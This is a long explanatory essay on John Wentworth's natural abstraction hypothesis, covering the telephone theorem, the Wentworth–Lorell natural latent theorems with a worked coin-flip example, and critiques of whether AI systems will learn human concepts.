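# The natural abstraction hypothesis and whether AI systems will share human concepts

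## What does the hypothesis claim, and why would it matter for AI?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has compact summaries that many kinds of mind will learn, and that ordinary human concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", are mostly summaries of this sort. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, developed it as part of his work on AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want. If the hypothesis is true, an AI that learns to predict the world will end up with something similar to the human concept of a tree or a person, even if nobody builds it in. Otherwise, an AI could predict the world very well and still contain nothing that matches the things people care about.

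### A gas and a tree

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information needed for some predictions and drops the rest. The standard example is a gas in a closed box. A litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of every one. *Public Static* (2020), an early post by Wentworth, keeps only a few statistics, such as the number of particles and their average energy (which is what temperature measures), and these are enough to predict the pressure very precisely. Solid objects can be summarised just as well. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he points out that six numbers give a water bottle's position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid, although the bottle contains about a mole of particles.

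Temperature is also a latent variable, meaning something a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. A tree is a latent variable too, because the eye receives only light and the brain infers the tree to explain it. A learning system's world model is the part that makes such inferences, representing how the environment works and predicting it. A mind or model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world.

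Two world models can make all the same predictions and still have different ontologies. This worry, which Wentworth and Lorell (2025) trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in *Natural Latents*, is the main reason to doubt that an AI's concepts must resemble anyone else's. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) illustrates it with a human and a robot looking at the same tree. They may not both think of the tree as a thing at all, and if they talk about it, they may not be talking about the same thing.

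Researchers can examine a neural network's internal activity directly. The network's representation of a concept is the pattern of activity that encodes it. If we treat each unit's activity as a coordinate, every state of the network is a point in a space with many dimensions. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that high-level concepts often behave roughly like directions in that space.

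### The difficulty of pointing at concepts

People care about trees, pets and other people, and hardly anyone cares about the state of a particular molecule. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), another of Wentworth's posts, argues that this is the main conceptual barrier to alignment, because it means that human values are defined over latent variables in human world models.

Suppose an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little news coverage. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as the others. If a few pictures do show mass graves, probably from news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds lower, the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. But the person wanted no genocide to happen, whether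 or not they heard about it.

So a goal has to refer to the actual state of the world and not to anyone's impression of it. But "person" and "happy" are variables in a human world model. If the AI adopts that model, it takes on human mistakes and predicts worse than it could, but if it keeps its own, better model, that model may not contain the variables the goal mentions. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants ghosts really to be happy, and there are no ghosts for the AI to make happy. Trees, by contrast, share a pattern that turns up all over the Earth. An observer can learn something about one tree by examining another, so even a very alien mind would have a reason to notice the pattern. In effect, the hypothesis is that most of what people care about is more like trees than ghosts.

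A model can predict well without representing human concepts. *Alignment By Default* (2020), also by Wentworth, imagines a model that simulates every molecule in a forest. It could predict anything a tree will do, yet no variable in it stands for a tree. To give it a goal about trees, someone would first need a rule for picking out the trees from among the molecules, which Wentworth calls the embedding. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of humans would likewise contain their values, but reading the values from it would be about as hard as reading them from the humans' bodies. Wentworth was struck that real neural networks trained only to predict their data often do have a simple embedding for "tree", such as a single neuron or a single direction in the network's activity. A perfect physics simulation would lack this feature, so predictive power can't fully explain it, and the hypothesis is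 meant to explain the rest.

### Three sub-claims, one of which is really four

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three parts:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
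- Convergence: many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

"Far away" can mean distant in space or in time. For example, the atoms in a gear move in countless ways, but only the gear's angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. Wentworth also uses the example of a sled on a slope. Billions of things might conceivably affect its speed, from the wetness of the snow to the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

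Each of the three parts needs a different test. Testing abstractability would mean simulating a realistic system in low-level detail, computing which information survives at a distance, and checking whether there is only a little of it. Testing human-compatibility would mean checking whether people recognise that information. Testing convergence would mean training several learning systems in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then looking for those abstractions inside the trained systems. Wentworth expected convergence to need theorems as well as experiments. The eventual aim was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that takes in any environment and outputs its abstractions in a standard form.

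*Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023), the most careful outside review of the programme, divides convergence into four claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The fourth also covers human-compatibility.

The first claim is that most minds learn subsets of one fairly small body of information. One mind may track a gear's rotation speed and another its temperature or mass, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom.

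The hypothesis also claims that the set of abstractions is roughly discrete. A mind could in principle track some blend aω + bT of the gear's rotational velocity ω and its temperature T, instead of tracking either one separately. Varying a and b gives a continuum of slightly different summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner take the hypothesis to imply that minds settle on ω and T rather than the blends, though the boundaries may be somewhat fuzzy. This matters because otherwise two minds could draw on the same information and still share no concepts.

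They add that general-purpose minds can learn the whole set. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn the concept after seeing very few examples. If AI systems and people both have this ability, people could learn an unfamiliar concept inside an AI just as quickly, unless it was too complicated for a human brain.

The hypothesis's final claim is that humans and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions. Wentworth writes much less about the models than about humans, although the link to alignment depends on both. Even if the claim is true, there may be many natural abstractions that people have no word for.

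### The argument step by step

Put together, the case for expecting an AI to contain the concepts that matter to people runs as follows.

1. The world abstracts well: for most systems, a summary far smaller than the system keeps what matters far away.
2. Where such a summary exists, many kinds of learning system arrive at approximately the same one.
3. People are among those systems, and their everyday concepts mostly pick out such summaries wherever there are any to pick out.
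4. Advanced AI systems are among them too, and are general enough to learn the summaries that people use.
5. The things people value are no exception: the concepts behind them are of the same kind as "tree".
6. AI world models store these concepts in simple embeddings.
7. Therefore value concepts are reachable inside AI world models, in the sense that someone could find them there and refer to them in specifying a goal.

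Any of the six premises could be false even if the others were true. If the first were false, for example, the exact position of every molecule in a tree could affect what happens a mile away. Minds might still be disposed to agree on compact summaries, but there would be hardly any to agree on. The first premise is the safest of the six. Chan, Lang and Jenner regard some version of it as uncontentious, and it is hard to see how science could have progressed if sleds and gears had to be tracked atom by atom.

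The second premise fails if the world can be summarized equally well in too many ways. Each learner would then have its own blend of velocity and temperature and predict as well as the others, but translating between them would be difficult. The third premise fails if machines share concepts with each other but not with people. "Chair" may be a concept that only people use. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* observes that stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats are built very differently, and worries that all they have in common is that one person can sit on them, which is a different kind of similarity from the one that dogs or gases share.

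The fourth premise might fail because an AI's experience is too narrow, like that of the person who has never seen snow. An AI might also have less use for the concept "tree" because it has enough computing power to follow the world in finer detail than people can, in the extreme case by simulating it molecule by molecule.

Most of the doubt concerns the fifth premise. Even if the concept of a tree passes every test, the concept of love could fail. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), an annual account of his research, argues that concepts such as love and humour depend on the particular architecture of human minds and so may come less naturally to an AI. In 2020, Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values. The worked examples in this literature do little to settle the matter because, as *A Test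 Suite for Concepts* points out, they are nearly always gases, dogs, teacups or trees and very rarely friendship or goodness.

The sixth premise can fail even if all the right information is present. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version of a concept carries the same information as the original but is useless to anyone trying to read it.

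If each premise had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the conclusion would have about a 53% chance of being true. The premises are probably not independent, since if AI systems reliably learn the concept "tree", they are more likely to learn "person" too. Still, the calculation is a good reason to be less confident about values than about gases. Even if the conclusion is true, an AI could have an excellent concept of human happiness, one that anyone inspecting the AI could easily find, and still pursue something else entirely.

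The hypothesis could be useful even if it is only partly true. In the most favourable case that Chan, Lang and Jenner consider, human values are themselves natural abstractions. Even crude alignment methods might then work, because the AI would already have the right concept and developers would only have to get the AI to pursue it. If AI systems share most ordinary human concepts but not values, researchers who study the insides of networks should at least find concepts they recognise. And if AI systems don't share human concepts by default, researchers may have to put more effort into making them do so.

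### History

Wentworth published the main ideas in 2020, in posts on abstraction, alignment by default and the pointers problem. In April 2021 he announced a project to test the hypothesis, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and at least six months to work on it. When Chan, Lang and Jenner published their critique in March 2023, almost two years later, they found no major experiments and no theorem that implied any form of convergence. Progress came first in the theory. In September 2025 Wentworth and Lorell proved conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its latent variable is a function of another agent's, assuming both agents make the same predictions. At the end of 2025, *The Plan* described this as a foothold, but said it explains much more about which information a mind needs to pass around than about how a mind would represent it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*,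 an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time equivalents work directly on the programme.

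## Why would different minds settle on the same summaries?

If the hypothesis is true, two minds with different senses, goals and computing power will still throw away mostly the same details. Wentworth argues from physics that most details of a system never reach anything far away in a usable form, so a mind that deals with the system from a distance can't use them, however that mind works inside.

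### Why detail disappears with distance

The physical argument, as Chan, Lang and Jenner present it, relies on two facts. Interactions are local, so one thing can affect a distant thing only through everything in between. Nearly every step along the way also adds noise, meaning influences that nobody is tracking, and after enough steps the noise drowns out most of the original information. Their example is a mouse running away from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat affects the air around it, but that effect is lost in the noise before the mouse could use it. The cat's position and direction have more stable effects, and they would matter to the mouse for many goals besides staying alive.

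Chaos makes the loss much faster. In Heninger's (2023) example of a pinball machine, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom (a tenth of a nanometre) has grown about 240 million times, to the size of a disk (a couple of centimetres). Better measurement hardly helps, because locating the ball ten times more precisely would let a player predict fewer than two extra bounces.

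For the same reason, the argument might apply even to minds far more capable than people. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* concludes that, if 10^22 colliding hard balls are a good model of some gas, a superintelligence would make the same predictions about it as a human scientist. Both would measure the conserved quantities, such as the total energy, and treat everything else as random within the limits those quantities set. Knowing a thousand times more about the individual molecules would improve the forecast only briefly.

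In a sealed, insulated box, collisions scramble the molecules' velocities but don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume, so information about those quantities survives. Other information survives because it exists in many copies. The exact velocity of a single atom in a gear exists only in that atom, but anyone can work out how fast the gear is turning from any small patch of it, by averaging the velocities of the atoms there and allowing for the patch's distance from the axis.

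Conservation and copying of information go together. If information passes faithfully through many layers of matter, every layer contains a copy of it. Conversely, if the same information appears in many distant places, it must have reached them without much loss.

### The telephone theorem

In the party game Telephone, people whisper a message down a line, and by the end it is usually garbled. Wentworth's post *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) models the physical world in the same way. Suppose someone tries to measure a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The temperature is the message, and each layer of air passes it on to the next. The outer air is cooler than the toaster by a predictable amount, so a careful observer can correct for that, but not for small random air currents. The layers can also be moments in time, such as successive snapshots of the gas in a box.

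Call the layers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Each layer has to separate the earlier layers from the later ones completely, so that M₁ can affect M₃ only through M₂. (Statisticians call this a Markov chain.) Now define fₙ(Mₙ) = P(M₁ | Mₙ), which is the best set of probabilities for the original message that anyone could work out from layer n. The theorem has two parts:

- fₙ(Mₙ) keeps everything in layer n that bears on the original message. In symbols, P(M₁ | Mₙ) = P(M₁ | fₙ(Mₙ)).
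- As n increases, fₙ(Mₙ) settles down to a limit. Far enough along the chain, P(M₁ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁), so moving one layer further out makes almost no difference to what an observer can infer.

The proof uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A layer can't contain more information about the original message than the layer before it, so I(M₁; Mₙ) never rises as n increases. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and the drops from one layer to the next shrink towards zero. Each drop equals I(M₁; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), the information about the original message that layer n contains and layer n+1 lacks. Once that is close to zero, both layers support nearly the same inferences about the original message.

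Wentworth takes this to mean that, over a long enough chain, information either gets through almost perfectly or disappears. In the game, players may reliably pass on the message's length while garbling its words. He argues that only quantities like this, which match from each layer to the next, can carry information a long way.

The match doesn't have to be exact at any particular layer. Wentworth imagines someone cutting two new pieces of string to match the length of an old one, with a small random error in each, then throwing the old one away and repeating the process with every new string. No string exactly matches the one it was copied from, but the number of strings doubles each round, so each round adds less error to their average length. If a single cut has an error variance of σ², successive rounds add σ²/2, σ²/4, σ²/8 and so on to the variance of the average, for a total of σ².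 After any number of rounds, the average is still at least as accurate as one direct measurement of the original string.

A commenter on the post calls the theorem's mathematics "pretty tautological", because the first part is true by definition and the second only means that information can't go on disappearing forever. In an appendix to their critique, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. If every layer copied the previous one perfectly, the theorem would still hold, and the "summary" would be the whole message. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a fairly low-dimensional summary, but it doesn't show that. The reason to expect small summaries is still the physics of noise and chaos.

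The summary in the theorem also depends on the choice of starting point and layers for the chain. Wentworth's later definitions therefore rely on repeated information instead of distance. One of them, described by Chan, Lang and Jenner, uses a procedure that erases one variable in a system, redraws it at random in a way that fits all the others, and repeats this many times with different variables. Any information about the original state that can still be recovered at the end must have been stored in more than one place. A gear's rotation speed survives because the remaining patches always determine the speed of the missing one.

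### Alice and Bob

Wentworth and Lorell turn the idea of copying into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Alice explains what she sees using a latent variable A, and Bob uses a latent variable B. Alice wants to know whether A is a function of B, so that anyone who knew B could work out A. She wants this to hold whatever latent variable Bob uses, subject to a few conditions.

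Alice and Bob both make predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. These could be two well-separated regions of a gas, or the first and second halves of a long series of die rolls. The theorem needs them to divide the world into the same two parts, and it needs two further assumptions:

- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probabilities P(X₁, X₂). Alice and Bob may disagree about anything else.
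- Mediation: each agent's latent variable fully explains the connection between the two parts. Writing Λ for either A or B, this means P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The bias of a die is an example of mediation. If the first hundred rolls contain a lot of sixes, an observer should expect more sixes than usual in the next hundred. But someone who already knew the die's exact bias would learn nothing about the next hundred rolls from the first hundred, because the bias accounts for the whole connection between them.

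The theorem's other main ingredient is redundancy. A latent variable Λ is redundant if each part of the system determines it on its own, so that Λ = g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂) for some functions g₁ and g₂. For example, almost any small patch in a picture of a bike is enough to identify the bike's colour. Real cases are rarely exact, so the approximate condition is H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each part Xᵢ. Here H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, left after seeing Xᵢ, and ε is a small number.

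A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent, at least approximately. Any region with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the exact state of one region doesn't help you predict the exact state of another region some distance away.

The same reasoning can apply to kinds of things. From either of two random groups of 10,000 dogs, someone could work out roughly what dogs in general are like, including their typical size and number of legs. A single dog wouldn't be enough, because it might be unusual, such as a dog with three legs. Once someone knows the general properties of dogs, the quirks of the dogs in one group help very little in predicting the dogs in the other. These general properties are therefore close to a natural latent over large groups of dogs.

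Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant latent variable. Suppose B mediates between X₁ and X₂, so X₁ adds no information about X₂ once B is known. Suppose also that A is redundant, so X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. If B left some doubt about A, looking at X₁ would settle it. But A is also a function of X₂, so settling the doubt would provide new information about X₂. Mediation rules this out, so B must determine A.

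The theorem also holds approximately. Let δ be the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still share once B is known, which is zero if B mediates perfectly. Then

H(A | B) ≤ δ + 2ε.

The ε appears twice because there may be some error in recovering A from X₁ and some more in recovering it from X₂.

The second theorem answers Alice's question. Given the assumptions, she can guarantee that A is a function of B if and only if A is a natural latent. If A is a natural latent, it is redundant, and Bob's latent variable mediates, so B determines A by the first theorem. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. It satisfies mediation because X₂ adds nothing about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's guarantee must hold for any mediating variable Bob chooses, so X₁ alone must determine A. By the same argument, X₂ alone must also determine A. These two requirements are the redundancy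 condition.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that anyone can compute it from any other mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, because every other redundant variable is a function of it. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same two parts of the world, each can translate the other's concept perfectly, or almost perfectly in the approximate case.

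Wentworth and Lorell apply this to science as well as to minds. General relativity has to agree with Newtonian gravity where Newton's theory works. A scientist who wants today's concepts to survive the next scientific revolution could check whether those concepts are natural latents. If they are, and today's theory correctly predicts the relevant parts of the world, any later theory that fully explains how those parts are connected must contain the same information.

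The assumptions are demanding, though. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, so the theorem is of little use on subjects where one of them is much better informed. They might still agree about two regions of a gas while disagreeing about the stock market. Bob must also fully explain the connection between the two parts. If he treats some of it as coincidence, δ is larger and the guarantee is weaker.

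### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example of the first theorem, in which a third character, Carol, has a coin of unknown bias. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The median is whichever side came up more often. Before she starts, she considers every bias equally likely, from a coin that never lands heads to one that always does.

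The two batches of flips are X₁ and X₂. The coin's bias is the mediator B, and δ = 0 because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median of the first batch is the redundant variable A. Carol can calculate it from X₁ and can usually guess it from X₂. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, for example, both batches will almost certainly contain more heads than tails, so their medians will match. The guess is unreliable only if the coin is very close to fair.

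On average, the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the first batch's median is in serious doubt only if the bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers 6% of the possible biases. The uncertainty is about one bit inside the range, where guessing the median is nearly a coin toss, and almost zero outside it, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

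The theorem then gives a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knew the coin's exact bias would have at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with one bit for someone who knew nothing about the coin. Carol can read the median from the first batch without error, so only the second batch contributes, and a more careful version of the proof lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, which is closer to the true figure of about 0.04.

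If Alice thinks only about which side the coin favours and Bob thinks about its exact bias, Alice's concept therefore translates almost perfectly into Bob's. His doesn't translate into hers, because coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time both favour heads. Alice's concept is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch contains 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 too, and "this coin favours heads" doesn't explain why.

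The exact bias has the opposite problem. It mediates perfectly, but a batch of 1,000 flips leaves more than five bits of uncertainty about its first three decimal places. The more Carol rounds the bias, the easier it is to recover from a single batch, but the more unexplained connection remains between the batches. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, which is reasonable if "approximate" allows for some compromise between the two errors.

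The choice of parts also affects how good the approximation is. If each of 1,000 rolls is a separate part, a single part is almost useless for estimating the bias. The error in the proven bound also grows with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell recommend splitting the rolls into two halves of 500, each of which gives a decent estimate.

An earlier version of their paper used a looser condition that suits the coin better. Roughly, each part had to give as good an estimate of the latent variable as the whole system would, even if the estimate left some uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell knew that the stricter condition gave a cleaner theory, but they chose the looser one because they wanted results general enough to apply to the real world. They later called that version mediocre, because the looser condition weakened the guarantee and attached a confusing caveat to everything. The current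 theorem has a much clearer guarantee, but applying it to something like a coin's bias takes more care.

### What Bob can compute and what he stores

The theorem is about what someone could compute from Bob's latent variable, and that variable can simply be the raw data. In the coin example, Bob might store the full sequence of 1,000 heads and tails and nothing else. Anyone who read his memory could count the heads and find the median, but nothing in his memory stands for "favours heads". Likewise, if Bob stores the position and velocity of every molecule in one region of a gas, someone could calculate the temperature with a simple average, but Bob has no variable for temperature.

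The molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest could likewise meet every condition of the theorem and still have no simple embedding for "tree". The theorem guarantees only that someone could work out Alice's concept from Bob's, however long that would take.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that Bob might store natural latents anyway because memory and bandwidth are limited. The full sequence of flips takes 1,000 bits to write down, while the number of heads, which is between 0 and 1,000, takes just under ten. The order of the flips is irrelevant to the next batch, so Bob can keep only the count and predict just as well. If he had only ten bits to spare, he would have to store something like the count. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so where one exists, a system with a bottleneck between its inputs and its predictions has a reason to represent it there.

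The need for reliability may also lead different minds to the same summaries. A system that must keep working when any one of its inputs fails can depend only on information that the other inputs also contain. A natural latent contains all the information that such a system can safely use.

Both suggestions are plausible, but they are informal arguments rather than theorems. Wentworth and Lorell write only that we should "intuitively expect" systems of these kinds to use natural latents often. They don't show how tight a bottleneck has to be before a system drops the raw data. A large network might have room for both a good summary and plenty of irrelevant detail.

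Limited memory also doesn't explain why the summary would be easy to read. Suppose Bob assigns the numbers from 0 to 1,000 to the possible counts of heads in a random order, and stores the assigned number instead of the count. He still needs only ten bits, and he can predict the next batch just as well using a lookup table. But anyone who found the number 412 in his memory would have no idea what it meant. Under the theorems, the scrambled code and the ordinary count are the same latent variable.

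In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner made this criticism of the earlier results, using the one-way permutation as their example. Wentworth agreed, and replied that the form in which minds store abstractions had been his main focus for the past month. The 2025 theorems give a reason to expect that an AI's latent variables will contain the information in human concepts, at least where those concepts are natural latents, but they don't address how that information is stored. Something else must explain why real networks often store concepts in a simple form.

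### Gaps in the proofs

When Chan, Lang and Jenner published their review, the theory consisted mainly of the telephone theorem and arguments about redundant information, many of them not fully worked out. They thought people should judge most of the hypothesis's main claims on other evidence. The 2025 paper has since closed some of the gaps they found.

One problem was the theory's reliance on infinite limits. The telephone theorem describes what happens after infinitely many layers, but people mostly use concepts at ordinary distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy it matters no more than the vibration of a single atom. Taken literally, a theory about infinite distances would discard the gear's speed along with everything else.

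Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made a similar point in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023). He shared Wentworth's hopes for the project but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". He couldn't see how a theorem about infinitely many variables could explain the concept of a window, when the world has only finitely many windows. Wentworth replied that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty" of extending the results to finite cases.

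The 2025 theorems largely fix this. They require only two parts of a system, and they quantify the error. They can also give some of the telephone theorem's results without an infinite chain. Suppose a system runs for a fixed time while part of its state almost certainly stays the same and the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. Wentworth and Lorell expect the unchanged part to be an approximate natural latent between the system's starting and ending states. For a gear spinning freely on a good bearing, the unchanged part could be its speed over the next second, even though friction will eventually stop it.

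No one has yet proved that the summaries are small. In 2022, Wentworth wrote that the first part of his hypothesis, which concerns low-dimensional summaries, was "now basically proven". Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theorems did not address dimension. Wentworth agreed and admitted that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from his experience with physics that only a few quantities would survive over long distances, and he now thought this might not be true in general. The 2025 paper doesn't limit the size of the summaries either. If X₁ and X₂ are identical copies of an encyclopedia, the natural latent is the entire encyclopedia.

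A system may also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read from either part of the system alone and the two parts are independent once that quantity is known. Many systems have no such quantity. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate ones, such as temperature, but how common these are is an empirical question.

Another attempt to fill in the theory failed. Wentworth hoped to show that, given a system's abstractions, the remaining low-level detail would follow a mathematically convenient form called an exponential family. This would have made abstractions much easier to compute. In 2022 he mentioned a proof, but he later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong and that he thought the whole statement was 80% likely to be false. Several other early arguments were also only sketches, so the full proofs in the 2025 paper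 are an improvement in themselves.

The theorems also treat everything that two parts share as one unit, so they give no reason for minds to track a gear's velocity ω and temperature T rather than blends of the two. If two patches of the gear share both quantities, the natural latent between them is the pair (ω, T). But the pair (ω + T, ω − T) contains the same information, so the theorems count it as equivalent. Chan, Lang and Jenner noticed this about the earlier results, and it also applies to the new ones.

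The convergence theorem that was missing in 2023 would be what Wentworth calls a selection theorem, a proof that systems under a certain kind of pressure, such as natural selection or training, will develop a certain property. The 2025 paper comes closer to one because its guarantee covers any Bob who meets the conditions, however strange his concepts are. But it assumes agents who already have accurate models with suitable latent variables. The largest gap is that nobody has proved that evolution or neural network training reliably produces such agents.

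## Does what counts as natural depend on the observer?

The guarantee that Wentworth and Lorell prove applies only if Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, but the mathematics doesn't require this, and a concept that is natural under one division can fail to be natural under another. If observers can divide the world however they like, their agreement may depend more on how they choose to divide it than on the world itself.

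### Two particles on a line

Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the problem with two particles. A coin toss decides whether both particles are to the right of zero or both to the left, and each then lands at a random point within a metre of zero on that side. Measuring either position, x₁ or x₂, reveals which side both particles are on. Once you know the side, knowing one particle's position doesn't help you predict the other's. The side is therefore an exact natural latent.

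We can also describe the same particles by their centre of mass, c = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and their separation, d = x₂ − x₁. These two numbers contain the same information as the positions, because x₁ = c − d/2 and x₂ = c + d/2. We can still tell the side from the centre of mass, but not from the separation. If d is 0.2 metres, the particles are as likely to be at 0.1 and 0.3 as at −0.3 and −0.1.

This is enough to break the guarantee. Bob can use either part alone as his latent variable. If the parts are c and d and he chooses d, nobody could work out Alice's concept, "which side", from his.

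Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred division, because things directly affect only what is near them. It would be strange to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and an animal's senses wouldn't normally deliver them mixed. Observers can still describe each patch differently, but that is harmless. For example, if Bob measures x₁ in feet, it still reveals the side.

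Jenner was not convinced, because physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which mixes particles that may be far apart. He also doubted that local and non-local descriptions can be cleanly separated, since many small changes, each mixing only a few neighbours, can add up to one that mixes everything.

Wentworth's reply is fairly convincing for gases and gears. The 2025 theorem needs only one division that both agents accept, and any observer with a body, even a physicist who prefers centres of mass, can look at one place and then another. The reply is less helpful for concepts without a location. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water make three objects, but none of them alone contains information about the number three. You could compare many groups of three, but only after deciding what counts as a group.

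### When translation takes too long

Two observers can also fail to share a concept because of limits on computation. Suppose Alice's latent variable is X and Bob's is f(X), where f is a one-way permutation, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each value of f(X) comes from exactly one value of X, so the mutual information I(X; f(X)) is as large as it can be. By the theorems' standard, Alice and Bob have the same concept, even though Alice could not in practice recover X from f(X).

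In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a version of information theory for observers with limited computing power, in which the same data can be structured for one observer and random for another. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret number, called a seed, into a long string of digits. Someone who has the seed can predict every digit, but if the generator is secure, no efficient method can predict the digits noticeably better than guessing without the seed.

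If such a string is cut into two long halves, each half will almost certainly determine the seed in principle. Once the seed is known, neither half gives any further information about the other. The seed is therefore a natural latent, but no realistic observer would find it. This is consistent with the theorem, because an observer who can't find the seed will treat the halves as unrelated and so make different predictions from one who can. But it shows that the theorem's assumptions are much easier to satisfy for agents with unlimited computing power.

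Limited computing power also gives minds a reason to form concepts. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. Some patterns, such as "gliders", travel across the grid predictably. An observer with unlimited computing power could apply the rules to every cell and ignore the gliders. A more limited observer would do better to learn which kinds of object appear and how they behave. Two observers with similar limits would have similar reasons to learn about gliders.

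An AI is unlikely to encode a concept with a one-way permutation by accident, because a concept it couldn't unscramble would be of little use to it in making predictions. It could more plausibly end up with a code that is convenient for it but awkward for everyone else, even if it shared an environment and a set of prediction tasks with people.

### Rabbits, gold and weeds

In Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at one of these also points at the others. Quine concluded that the evidence doesn't settle which translation is correct.

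Wentworth and Lorell answer that children learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of candidate meanings before they hear the word. If a word could instead refer to any grouping of 100 objects, it would have 2^100 possible meanings, or about 10^30. Each example of something the word applies to would rule out half of them, so three examples would still leave more than 10^29.

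Children learn words quickly, which is good evidence that humans share concepts. It's less clear whether they share them because they live in the same world or because they have similar brains, so the speed of word learning is much weaker evidence that a different kind of mind would share those concepts too.

Philosophers have a related dispute about natural kinds, which are categories that supposedly exist in the world whether or not anyone uses them. Gold is a good candidate, because every gold atom has 79 protons and measuring the melting point of one pure sample tells a chemist the melting point of all the others. "Weed" is a poor candidate, because weeds have little in common except that gardeners don't want them. Natural latents offer a way to make this distinction more precise, in terms of how much the members of a category reveal about each other. Some parts of many concepts are also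 more conventional than others. For example, a culture could easily do without the metre, but it would be surprising if it had no concept of distance.

Scientific concepts can change even when they refer to something real. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that "mass" doesn't mean the same thing in Newton's physics as in Einstein's. In Newton's theory, the mass of a whole is exactly the sum of the masses of its parts. In Einstein's, a hydrogen atom is lighter than a separate proton and electron, by about one part in 70 million. This is a problem for anyone who expects concepts to survive a scientific revolution unchanged, but less so for Wentworth and Lorell, whose theorems allow for small errors and apply only where the old and new theories make the same predictions.

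### Is temperature natural?

Some critics think the hypothesis has trouble even with gases. Part of their objection concerns coarse-graining, which means treating a group of microscopic states as one. Physicists calculate a gas's entropy by counting the microscopic states that fit its large-scale description. Because positions and velocities vary continuously, they first have to divide the possibilities into cells. Classical physics doesn't determine the size of the cells, so the entropy depends partly on a choice.

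For an ordinary gas, the choice of cell width is fairly harmless. Halving the width of every cell adds the same amount to the entropy of every large-scale state, so the differences in entropy between states stay the same. The choice of which states to group together matters much more. Someone who cared only about one molecule could group states by that molecule's position and ignore pressure.

Wentworth answers that caring about the molecule doesn't make it predictable. Because of chaos, an observer soon can't forecast its position any better than the gas's pressure, volume and temperature allow. These are still the right things to track, even though they give very little information about where the molecule will be. Wentworth accepts that an observer with different senses could start with different summaries. But chaos limits what any observer can predict, so observers with a wide range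 of instruments should end up tracking the same quantities.

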